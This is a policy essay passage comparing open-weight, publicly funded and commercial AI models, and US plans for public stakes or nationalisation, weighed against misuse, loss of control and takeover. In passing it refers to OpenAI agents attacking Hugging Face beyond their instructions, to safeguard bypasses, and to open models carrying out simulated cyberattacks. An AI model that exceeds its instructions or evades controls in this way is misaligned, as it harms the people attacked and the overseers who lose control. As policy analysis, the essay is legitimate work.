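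Secrecy weakens the evidence further. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a military has had five serious accidents with AI agents and that each had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that outsiders heard of none is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If each accident had an 80 per cent chance of becoming public, as might be true at a company whose victims can complain, that chance would be about 0.03 per cent. A government with no known accidents may therefore be careful or merely secretive. A fairer comparison needs models that were trained without a profit motive and that outsiders can examine.

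## Open-weight and publicly funded models

Apertus and OLMo come closest to meeting both conditions. Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI builds OLMo. Both publish their training data as well as the finished models, so outsiders can look for the source of unwanted behaviour. People often call these models open source, but they also use that term for models from Alibaba and Meta, which have shareholders.

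### What "open source" runs together

A developer can publish a model's weights, which lets anyone run and modify the model. It can publish the training data and code, which lets others check how it made the model. It can also work without a commercial aim, whatever it releases. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI, as Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) describe it, requires the weights, the code and information about the data, so a company could meet it and still build the model for profit.

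| Model | Developer | Public weights? | Public data and code? | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Yes | Yes | Public service |
| OLMo | Non-profit institute | Yes | Yes | Research |
| DeepSeek | Chinese company | Yes | Mostly no | Commercial, perhaps also national |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Many versions | Mostly no | Commercial, perhaps also national |
| Mistral's models | French company | Some | Mostly no | Commercial |
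| Llama | Meta | Yes | Mostly no | Commercial |
| Claude | Anthropic | No | No | Commercial |

The last column leaves out some complications. The Allen Institute gets computing power from Google and Nvidia. AI Singapore, a government initiative, trained the first versions of its SEA-LION model from scratch but later adapted models from Google and Alibaba, whose training data it couldn't inspect. Chinese companies give away models they could charge for, and Sanders and Schneier suggest in Schneier on Security that China hopes to gain wide use and perhaps national influence in return.

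### What open weights leave concentrated

Publishing a model's weights doesn't give anyone the machines to run it or to train the next one. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, argued that talk of openness distracts from this, and they developed the argument in a 2024 Nature article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. Someone who downloads the weights can study the model and build on it, but to train a competitor they would also need enormous datasets, extensive human labour and computing power that few companies can supply. They would probably need one of the same companies to reach customers. Publishing can even strengthen the company, because outsiders improve its software for free and design their products to work with it.

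Part of this argument is now out of date. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Open models can also be very cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares what pairs of models cost on security tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A company that overcharges its customers or cuts them off now has serious competition from anyone with enough chips to run open models.

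The argument about computing power has held up better. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). Even stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill more than 17 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most users will have to rent that hardware, often from the large cloud companies. Those companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

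Companies can also stop publishing weights. According to the policy institute Chatham House, OpenAI began as a non-profit committed to openness but said in 2023 that its original thinking had been wrong. It has since published the weights of some smaller models. Mistral started as an open-source laboratory in 2023 and withheld Mistral Large less than a year later. Meta, which had published Llama, offered its Muse Spark model only through its own interface in April 2026. People who have copies of the older models can keep them, but they can't make a company release the next one.

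### Apertus as a test of the profit explanation

*Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) presents Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, as evidence that public institutions can avoid the harms the paper blames on business strategies. Public grants gave the Swiss AI Initiative ten million hours of chip time a year on Alps, a supercomputer with nearly 11,000 Nvidia chips. The final training run for the first version of Apertus used about six million hours. At commercial rates, computing for the whole project would have cost between $36 million and $100 million, at most a tenth of what the largest commercial training run may soon cost. About 20 researchers spent most of their time on the project for six months. Swiss hydropower supplied the electricity.

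The absence of a profit motive is easiest to see in how the team collected its data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they used only openly available text and respected robots.txt, the file website owners use to list what automated crawlers should not access. Many sites had added restrictions only recently, so the team also applied the preferences of January 2025 to older copies of the web, which removed more than 2.5 million documents. Sanders and Schneier know of no other developer that goes so far. The team also filtered out personal information and used a training method designed to limit memorisation, which largely prevented the model from reproducing text word for word, even passages it had seen 128 times.

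A company could adopt all these rules, but its models would be worse. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that giving up some data, as a truly open project must, affects a model's general abilities. The profit explanation correctly predicts that an owner without shareholders will accept this loss in quality more readily. Companies have done better in one respect. They now pay some publishers for their content, and Sanders and Schneier see no sign that the Swiss team plans to do so.

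It is much harder to show that Apertus behaves better. Its answers shift to match users' opinions, as those of commercial models do, and Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* found that it reproduces the same stereotypes as those models. Asked to imagine a cleaner with three children who loves to cook, it described a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman called Maria Rodriguez. These tests were informal, and Apertus sometimes warned against generalising. But Bettina Messmer, one of its main developers, said that the first version hadn't specifically addressed gender inclusivity. In SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, the ethicist Ning Wang says that AI teams put performance first and leave inclusion for later, citing Apertus as her example. A university team evidently has this habit too, although critics often blame it on the market.

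Apertus is also less reliable in some uses. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tried it in a tool that answers citizens' questions about the city. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, followed instructions better than the first version and was more likely to indicate when it lacked information. It still lagged behind commercial models on Liip's top priority, whether the sources support every part of an answer. A resident asking about recycling collection times would probably get a better answer from a commercial model.

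The team tried to give Apertus public values. It wrote an eleven-article charter of Swiss civic values and surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, who on average agreed with 97 per cent of its principles. During training, the team used Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, to score how well Apertus's answers followed the charter, and trained Apertus to produce answers that scored highly.

Public ownership hasn't given the public much control either. The scientists developing Apertus deliberately keep the project independent of politicians, so voters have little direct say in how it develops. Running the model also costs money. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes a non-profit service as the official international deployer of Apertus. That service has relied on donated computing power and plans to explore subscriptions and advertising, which could bring back a commercial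 objective that the developers had left out.

### Purpose or weakness

None of this makes Apertus dangerous, and it has been put to good use. The canton of Ticino, for example, translates sensitive government documents with it instead of sending them to a company. But the model's harmlessness is little evidence that public ownership makes AI safe, because Apertus is much less capable than the systems that worry safety researchers.

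The first version of Apertus scored 69.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with over 92 per cent for GPT-5. Sanders and Schneier put it roughly level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Version 1.5 can interpret images and use tools more effectively, but Artificialy still finds it worse than other open-weight models at tasks that require a series of independent actions. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) concede in *Apertus 1.5* that fully open models generally trail those whose developers publish only the weights. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the announcement by ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) that the project doesn't aim to compete with the companies' frontier models.

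GPT-3.5 is therefore the right comparison. A company built and sold it, but it wasn't capable of anything like the attack on Hugging Face. If a commercial model and a public model of similar ability both pose little risk of escaping control, the more likely reason is that both are weak. Apertus's public purpose explains its cleaner data and its openness, but there is no good evidence that this purpose would keep a stronger version safe.

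The Apertus team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027, after training at a larger scale on the same supercomputer. Apertus will probably remain well behind the frontier, because it already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources.

### How far open weights trail the frontier

Companies' open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than Apertus is. The table compares the main estimates of their lag.

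| Estimate | What it covers | Average or range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

For its May estimate, Epoch combined many tests into one index. For each day of the period, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the lag since the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. This method is generous to open models, because one can count as having caught up while its score is still slightly lower. When Epoch required a higher score, the lag grew from four months to six.

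AISI tested two open models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against computer networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February. In the main network attack, it got only as far as a closed model from November. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer simulations.

The true gap may be larger than these figures. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and that companies don't always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four-month gap nearly eight months. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get their best performance,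 and the newsletter Interconnects adds that standard tests run models without the specialised coding software they trained with. Half a year is a reasonable rough figure, but the exact number of months is uncertain.

A few months can matter a great deal to defenders of computer systems. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders repair 15 per cent of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. A ten-month lag would leave 20 per cent still vulnerable (0.85¹⁰), while a four-month lag would leave 52 per cent (0.85⁴).

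### What an owner can do after release

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, ban users, repair the model's safeguards or switch it off. The company loses these powers over every copy that someone else downloads. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but AISI says people with the weights can often undo this easily. The Apertus team makes people accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the model, but this will do little to stop those who don't intend to obey it.

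The non-profit SaferAI tested a leading open model, GLM-5.2, on risky tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could also be used to make weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Closed models also have serious weaknesses. Another group, Far.ai, found hundreds of general ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the owners of closed models can fix a weakness for all users at once, while GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, can't fix copies on other people's machines.

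Open-weight models can't be withdrawn once they are released, and they are becoming more capable. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July and found that its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes conclude that it could attack a small, poorly defended business by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. However, the simulation had no human defenders, and Kimi K3 was still far behind the best models. In a test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best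 models did so for 20 flaws on average.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described a more practical danger. The makers of Firefox publish the code for a security fix before all users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. In an experiment the report summarises, GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim.

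Open-weight models are good evidence for the capability explanation. Once the weights are public, a criminal can do the same things with them whether a company, a charity or a ministry trained the model. An agent that exceeds its instructions would also be harder to stop. OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because it ran them, but no developer could shut down agents running on thousands of private machines.

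The owner's motives still matter before release, when it decides whether to publish the model and how much to test it first. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Its release may have served commercial or national aims, so the profit motive may be partly responsible. But the profit motive can also favour safety, because a company that charges for access has a reason to keep the model on its own computers, where it can enforce safeguards. A public laboratory with the principles of the Apertus team would give up that control, and with a model as capable as Kimi K3, it could do more harm than a company seeking profit.

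### Exclusive control against misuse

The best argument for publishing weights is that it limits what any one owner can do to everybody else. A company can't alter or withdraw a copy that runs on a customer's own machines, and it never sees the customer's data. A government can't cut off everyone's access by pressuring one supplier. Researchers can examine the model directly, which some safety work requires. Open models can also help victims of attacks, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

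Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, he says, but a hospital can't. This is a strong reply, because publishing the weights gives both sides the same model without making them equally able to use it. Hugging Face is an AI company with skilled engineers, while many of the organisations that criminals attack have hardly any.

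Which argument is better depends on the harm. Giving others a comparable model makes it harder to seize a country, because that takes a large advantage over everyone else. Spreading a disease takes no such advantage, only enough help to make it. Suppose that one user in a million would try to do this in a given year. With 100,000 users, the chance of at least one attempt is about 10 per cent. With ten million, an attempt is almost certain. Most attempts would fail, but a developer that keeps its model closed could also block some of them or ban the people responsible.

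Openness may also offer the least protection against a takeover when people most need it. Davidson's forecast for Forethought implies that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI automates AI research. If open models still trail by four months or more at that point, they would be far too weak to counter the leading model. They are more useful against the ordinary harms of concentration, such as high prices, surveillance of customers and dependence on a single supplier.

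Publishing a model like Apertus is therefore an easy decision, because it gives people independence from large companies and adds little to what criminals can already do. Kimi K3 is a harder case. The argument against publishing the weights is much stronger for a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a public developer should accept it too. The developer could still publish its data, charter and test results, and let outside researchers study the model on its computers. But it would then have exclusive control over a powerful system, and the public would need some way to overrule the developer.

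## What a change of ownership would alter

The power to overrule a developer is a control right. Several of the ownership plans that Americans debated in 2026 mainly concern cash-flow rights, which are claims on a company's earnings. Managers give these up more readily than control rights. A government that held only cash-flow rights could make a lot of money from an AI system it had no power to stop.

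The US government already has both kinds of right in other industries. In August 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and received no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The same year it obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto some of the company's decisions but pays it nothing. The government owns stakes in 41 private businesses, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

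### Shares in the earnings

Sam Altman of OpenAI has floated the most modest plan for AI. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, a stake, relays a Financial Times report that each leading company would hand 5 per cent of its equity to a public fund. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value 5 per cent of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, at about $800 billion. They expect the fund to run down over time. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while the price rose by 10 per cent a year, it would collect, in billions of dollars,

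80 × (1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1¹⁰) ≈ 1,400.

Hill and Menke think this is far too little for a country whose debt may pass $48 trillion by 2030, and they want a permanent fund instead. Selling the shares would also end any influence that came with them, though a 5 per cent shareholder rarely decides anything.

President Trump likes the idea of a stake. He said in June that it would almost become "a partnership with the American public". He later told TIME that he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, with Intel as the model. On 23 November he told CNBC that he would have loved a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems, such as charges of insider trading.

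### Shares in the decisions

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan on 18 June. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half the equity of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them to the Treasury. The company would have to do this for every class of share, so founders whose shares carry extra votes would also lose half their voting power.

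The fund would transfer control as well as money. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a seven-member commission would hold the shares, with one seat for an expert in AI safety. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would also appoint directors to each company's board. These directors would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare and other public goals even at the company's expense, and shareholders couldn't sue them for doing so.

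A holder of exactly half the votes can defeat any proposal that needs a majority but cannot pass one alone. Suppose a board splits five to five on whether to release a dangerous model. The tie stops the release if the company needs the board's approval, but allows it if managers may go ahead unless the board objects. The value of the public's half would depend heavily on rules like these.

TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing Congress at the time. Its prospects improved when Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Trump would presumably veto anything close to it.

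A golden share is a cheaper way to obtain control. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for golden shares that would let governments veto decisions when public safety is at risk, and for non-voting shares that would pay citizens. The public could have the veto without also receiving payments.

Outright nationalisation is the most far-reaching change of ownership within one country. In August, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that both companies become public agencies if they fail financially. The companies' research would move to national laboratories under Congress, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, proposes seizing the companies and offering their owners "$20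 and bus fare". The price paid to the owners doesn't affect what the new agency could do with the technology.

*Multinational AGI Consortium*, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023), proposes a single international institution to develop the most advanced AI. The institution's members would ban such work everywhere else.

| Plan | Who gets the companies' earnings? | Who decides what they build? |
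|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 5 per cent | Mostly private shareholders | Present management |
| Golden share | Private shareholders | Present management, subject to a veto |
| Senator Sanders's fund | Half private shareholders, half the public | Neither side can win a vote alone |
| Public laboratories | The public | An agency under Congress |
| International project | Member states | Member states together |

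### What a state shareholder wants

Two months before they proposed public laboratories, Sanders and Schneier (2026) warned in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that the senator's fund could backfire. They share the senator's aims, but a government that owns half of Nvidia gains when Nvidia's value doubles. They expect such a government to loosen regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI even where it isn't sensible, which would give companies more influence over the government.

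The senator's figures suggest that the pressure would be strong. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a payout of 5 per cent a year, which is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund couldn't sell its shares, and the senator expects the money to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same amount on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. He conceded that many of them don't yet make a profit. Once households expected the cheque, a commissioner would find it hard to vote against a lucrative product.

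Even small stakes create some of this pressure. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a 2 per cent share of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the value of the government's Intel shares rose to as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion. Officials who regulate the chip industry now have a government paper profit of over $30 billion to protect.

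Sanders and Schneier's historical example is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns shares in oil companies but hasn't made them greener. The comparison is a little unfair to the senator, since the fund isn't allowed to own more than 10 per cent of any company and the directors he proposes would have an explicit duty to put public goals first. But the Norwegian state also directly owns 67 per cent of Equinor, which still drills for oil, so even a majority stake evidently doesn't produce restraint unless the owner wants it.

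They would rather tax the companies, for example on the energy their data centres use, and build a public competitor like Apertus. Their own objection still partly applies to a tax, because a treasury that relies on it gains when data centres expand. But a government can raise the rate to discourage growth while still collecting money, which a shareholder can't easily do.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests keeping any public stake passive. A separate fund would hold it, with its votes capped or suspended, and the company would get no protection from competition law, liability or safety rules. Kalash also recognises that companies might welcome a small public stake because it could cost them less than tough regulation or a break-up. His safeguards would make that bargain less corrupt, but they would also remove any control the public might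 have gained.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, worries that a state owner would pursue political goals instead of profit, and that officials would decide which companies deserve support and perhaps what their models may output. He cites OECD reports which found that state-owned companies suffer from political interference and can be used for patronage. His best example is the Trump administration's use of its golden share in US Steel to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

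Thierer's prediction is the opposite of Sanders and Schneier's, but both predictions could be right about different officials. A fund manager with a payout to meet will want profits, while a president facing an election will want the plant to stay open. People who favour public ownership may also consider the plant's survival a success. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) ask whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a few companies remake work and public debate. Such a say is bound to be political. Wilkins and Tucker object that Trump's deals came with little or no public debate. A veto that a legislature defines in advance would meet that objection better than one a president negotiates privately.

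Preventing the state from owning shares wouldn't keep politics out either. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, less than two weeks after his departure. The White House had allegedly lobbied hard for his return, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, although the government owned no part of the company. Thierer himself complains that the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters over their coverage, although the commission doesn't own them.

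### Nursing homes, utilities and anthrax

Evidence about how owners affect a business is better in other industries than in AI. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues, 2024) examines American nursing homes that private equity firms had bought. These firms usually borrow much of the purchase price and hope to sell within a few years, so they have an unusually strong reason to raise earnings quickly.

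Comparing death rates directly would have been misleading, because the homes took in healthier patients after private equity firms bought them. Gupta and colleagues therefore used how far patients lived from these homes, since people tend to choose a nearby home and living close to one that a private equity firm owns shouldn't by itself make anyone more ill. They found that going to such a home raised short-stay patients' risk of death by about 11 per cent. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined. In a 2021 version of the study, they estimated about 20,000 additional deaths over twelve years.

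This is strong evidence that an owner's financial incentives can cause deaths even when the buildings and the basic service stay the same. But most American nursing homes already seek a profit, so the study compares owners with a very strong profit motive to owners who mostly have an ordinary one. It can't show how many deaths would be avoided if no owner sought a profit.

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, 2016) compares how well public and private owners of more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities obeyed two US environmental laws. Public owners broke the laws more often, and regulators treated them more gently.

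| Comparison | Public owners relative to private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: breaking the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals: high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals: fine after a violation | 20% less likely |
| Water utilities: health violations | 14% more |
| Water utilities: monitoring violations | 29% more likely |

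Konisky and Teodoro attribute this to regulators' weak hold over other parts of government. A fine on a city comes out of taxpayers' money, no regulator can put a city out of business, and a mayor who dislikes a rule can complain to other politicians. The city may also hesitate to raise water bills to pay for repairs, because the customers vote. Public and private utilities may differ in ways the comparison missed, and the gaps are modest. Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that an owner without shareholders will be more careful, so a public AI laboratory would need a regulator with the power to stop it.

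In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) identified 77 patients, 66 of whom died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and animals died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's role only in 1992.

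The plant had no shareholders, so the profit motive couldn't have caused the accident. The state created the hazard because it feared other states. The spores would have been just as deadly if a company had made them. Ownership may still have mattered, since a company would have had few customers for weapons-grade anthrax and more trouble hiding the deaths.

The harm in the nursing homes came from thousands of daily decisions about staff and money, which a different owner could make differently. At Sverdlovsk, a single mistake was enough to cause harm because the plant was making anthrax, and a better owner could only have made such a mistake less likely. Companion apps seem closer to the nursing homes, while a laboratory testing highly capable agents has more in common with the anthrax plant.

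### OpenAI's need for capital

An owner's purpose can also change after the founders choose it. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in December 2015 so that a duty to earn returns wouldn't shape its research. By 2019 it had decided it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a subsidiary that could accept investment. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their stake and left the non-profit's board in control.

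In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it couldn't run the company without its employees and computing power.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The change also removed the cap on returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control through its power to appoint directors, but it had only about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. Most of the rights to the company's profits had gone to investors and employees.

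Schneier and Sanders conclude that market incentives co-opted both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's history supports this, but it needed capital because computing power is expensive, and a public laboratory would have to pay for that too. A legislature that provided the money would want something in return, perhaps jobs in members' districts or a lead over China, so public funding would change the pressure on the laboratory's mission without removing it.

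Investors' wishes don't determine everything a company does. OpenAI won't sell shares to the public in 2026, and Altman told Fortune that doing so now would be unwise given the safety situation. It is hard to know how much the company gave up, because OpenAI could still raise money privately and the New York Times had already reported in June that it didn't plan to list in 2026. The newspaper's sources linked that decision to SpaceX's stock market debut.

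### Three factors that multiply

Invented numbers can show how a change of owner might affect the risk of losing control of a frontier system. Suppose that

risk = chance that someone builds it × chance that it is misaligned × chance that the fault goes uncaught.

With values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, the risk is 5 per cent. The table shows what different new owners might do to it.

| Owner | Built | Misaligned | Uncaught | Risk |
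|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in a commercial race | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5% |
| State that takes more care | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| State in a race with another state | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Careful but secretive state | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4% |
| The same state with a bigger budget | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.6% |

In the last row, the new owner halves the chance of misalignment, but the public ends up in slightly more danger. This is because secrecy keeps outsiders from catching the fault, and the bigger budget makes the system more likely to be built.

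Because the factors multiply, no fixed share of the risk belongs to profit or to capability. Suppose that removing the profit motive would halve the second factor and that a limit on computing power would halve the first. The limit would lower the risk from 5 percent to 2.5 percent if it were imposed first, but only from 2.5 percent to 1.25 percent if the profit motive had already been removed.

### Commercial harm

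A public stake of 5 per cent would not change the companies' products. If the stake were worth $800 billion, it would come to a one-time sum of about $2,300 per American, and someone manipulated by a companion app would receive no more than anyone else. A golden share that covered only public safety wouldn't apply to advertising or subscription tricks either.

The senator's commission could do more, because its directors could vote against a manipulative feature and one of its seats is for a representative of privacy interests. But the annual dividend would give the directors a reason to approve such a feature. The best version of his plan would probably give them no responsibility for the dividend.

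Public laboratories would help most, though they would help less with sycophancy than with advertising and companion apps. Schneier and Sanders would ban payments from advertisers who want their brands promoted. The nursing-home evidence suggests that weakening such incentives can bring large benefits. But a public agency might be slow to improve a bad service if its users had nowhere else to go. A public competitor avoids that problem by leaving the companies in business, but it protects only the people who choose it. An international project might have the same benefits as a public laboratory if it served consumers at all, though its supporters want it for other reasons.

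### Loss of control

A small government stake does nothing to keep a system under control, and may do harm if it makes the government more eager for the companies to grow. A golden share could be useful if its holder learned of a danger in time. A veto over releases wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, so the holder would also need the right to inspect training and testing and to stop them.

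American Action Forum objects that the senator's fund would put government directors with the same goals on the boards of rival companies, which could lead to coordination across the industry. That might raise prices for consumers, but it could be the plan's best feature for safety, because the companies could slow down together and a common owner would reduce the enmity that drives the racing model. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how the companies compete, so the fund would be much more useful with an exception for safety.

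Merging the American laboratories into public agencies would end the race between them, though not the one with China. Schneier and Sanders would also limit training resources and give up the goal of artificial general intelligence, a system that could replace people in most work. If an agency kept to those limits, the danger would fall mainly because it had built less capable systems. Congress could impose the same limits on private companies.

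Their plan has two weaknesses as a safety measure. It would cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels and let dissatisfied researchers leave, and some of those researchers would take their skills to the remaining private laboratories or abroad. It would also nationalise the companies only if the market rejected them. Investors are most likely to reject AI companies whose systems disappoint, so nationalisation would probably not happen if the systems proved highly capable, which is when they would be most dangerous. Anthropic's successful listing in November already suggests that the market will not reject these companies.

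An international project is the only plan here that addresses rivalry between states, and it does so only if the United States and China both join. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear plants, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. A country with a lead in AI would probably want similar terms, and its rival would have the same reason to reject them.

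### Seizure of power

Giving the public a passive 5 per cent stake in AI companies wouldn't stop a company chief or a president from misusing obedient AI. Dividends would help people who lost their wages to automation, but they wouldn't restore the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Governments can also cut dividends. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and in 2016 the governor halved the payment with a veto, which the state's supreme court upheld.

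A golden share would let a president obstruct a company without letting him direct it, provided the law limited it to a true veto. Even then, he might offer to approve a valuable product in return for a political favour. Publishing every veto and letting courts review it would make such a bargain harder.

The senator's commission would put more people between a chief executive and the use of a powerful system. Its members would need Senate confirmation and would have to come from more than one party, which would restrain a president too. But a company with the commission's representatives on its board might not have refused the Pentagon's terms the way Anthropic did. The protection would depend on whether commissioners could keep their jobs after defying the president who nominated them.

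Public ownership of AI laboratories would prevent company chiefs from using them to gain power, but it would make it easier for the president to do so. Some commenters on Schneier and Sanders's essay raised this objection, and one predicted that the current administration would use such agencies for authoritarian control. Congressional oversight would help only if Congress were willing to confront the president. Stronger safeguards would include giving the laboratories' directors fixed terms, keeping their systems out of the army's chain of command, and requiring several institutions to approve the most dangerous uses. All three are meant to preserve subordinates' ability to refuse orders, which has restrained rulers in the past.

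An international project would require the consent of the most people, because no single government could legally direct it. It would also put the world's strongest system on some country's territory. A host government that sent soldiers into the building could gain the kind of lead that makes a takeover possible, with no rival developer left to resist it. Member states could reduce this danger by dividing the computing power among several countries, so no host could run the whole system alone.
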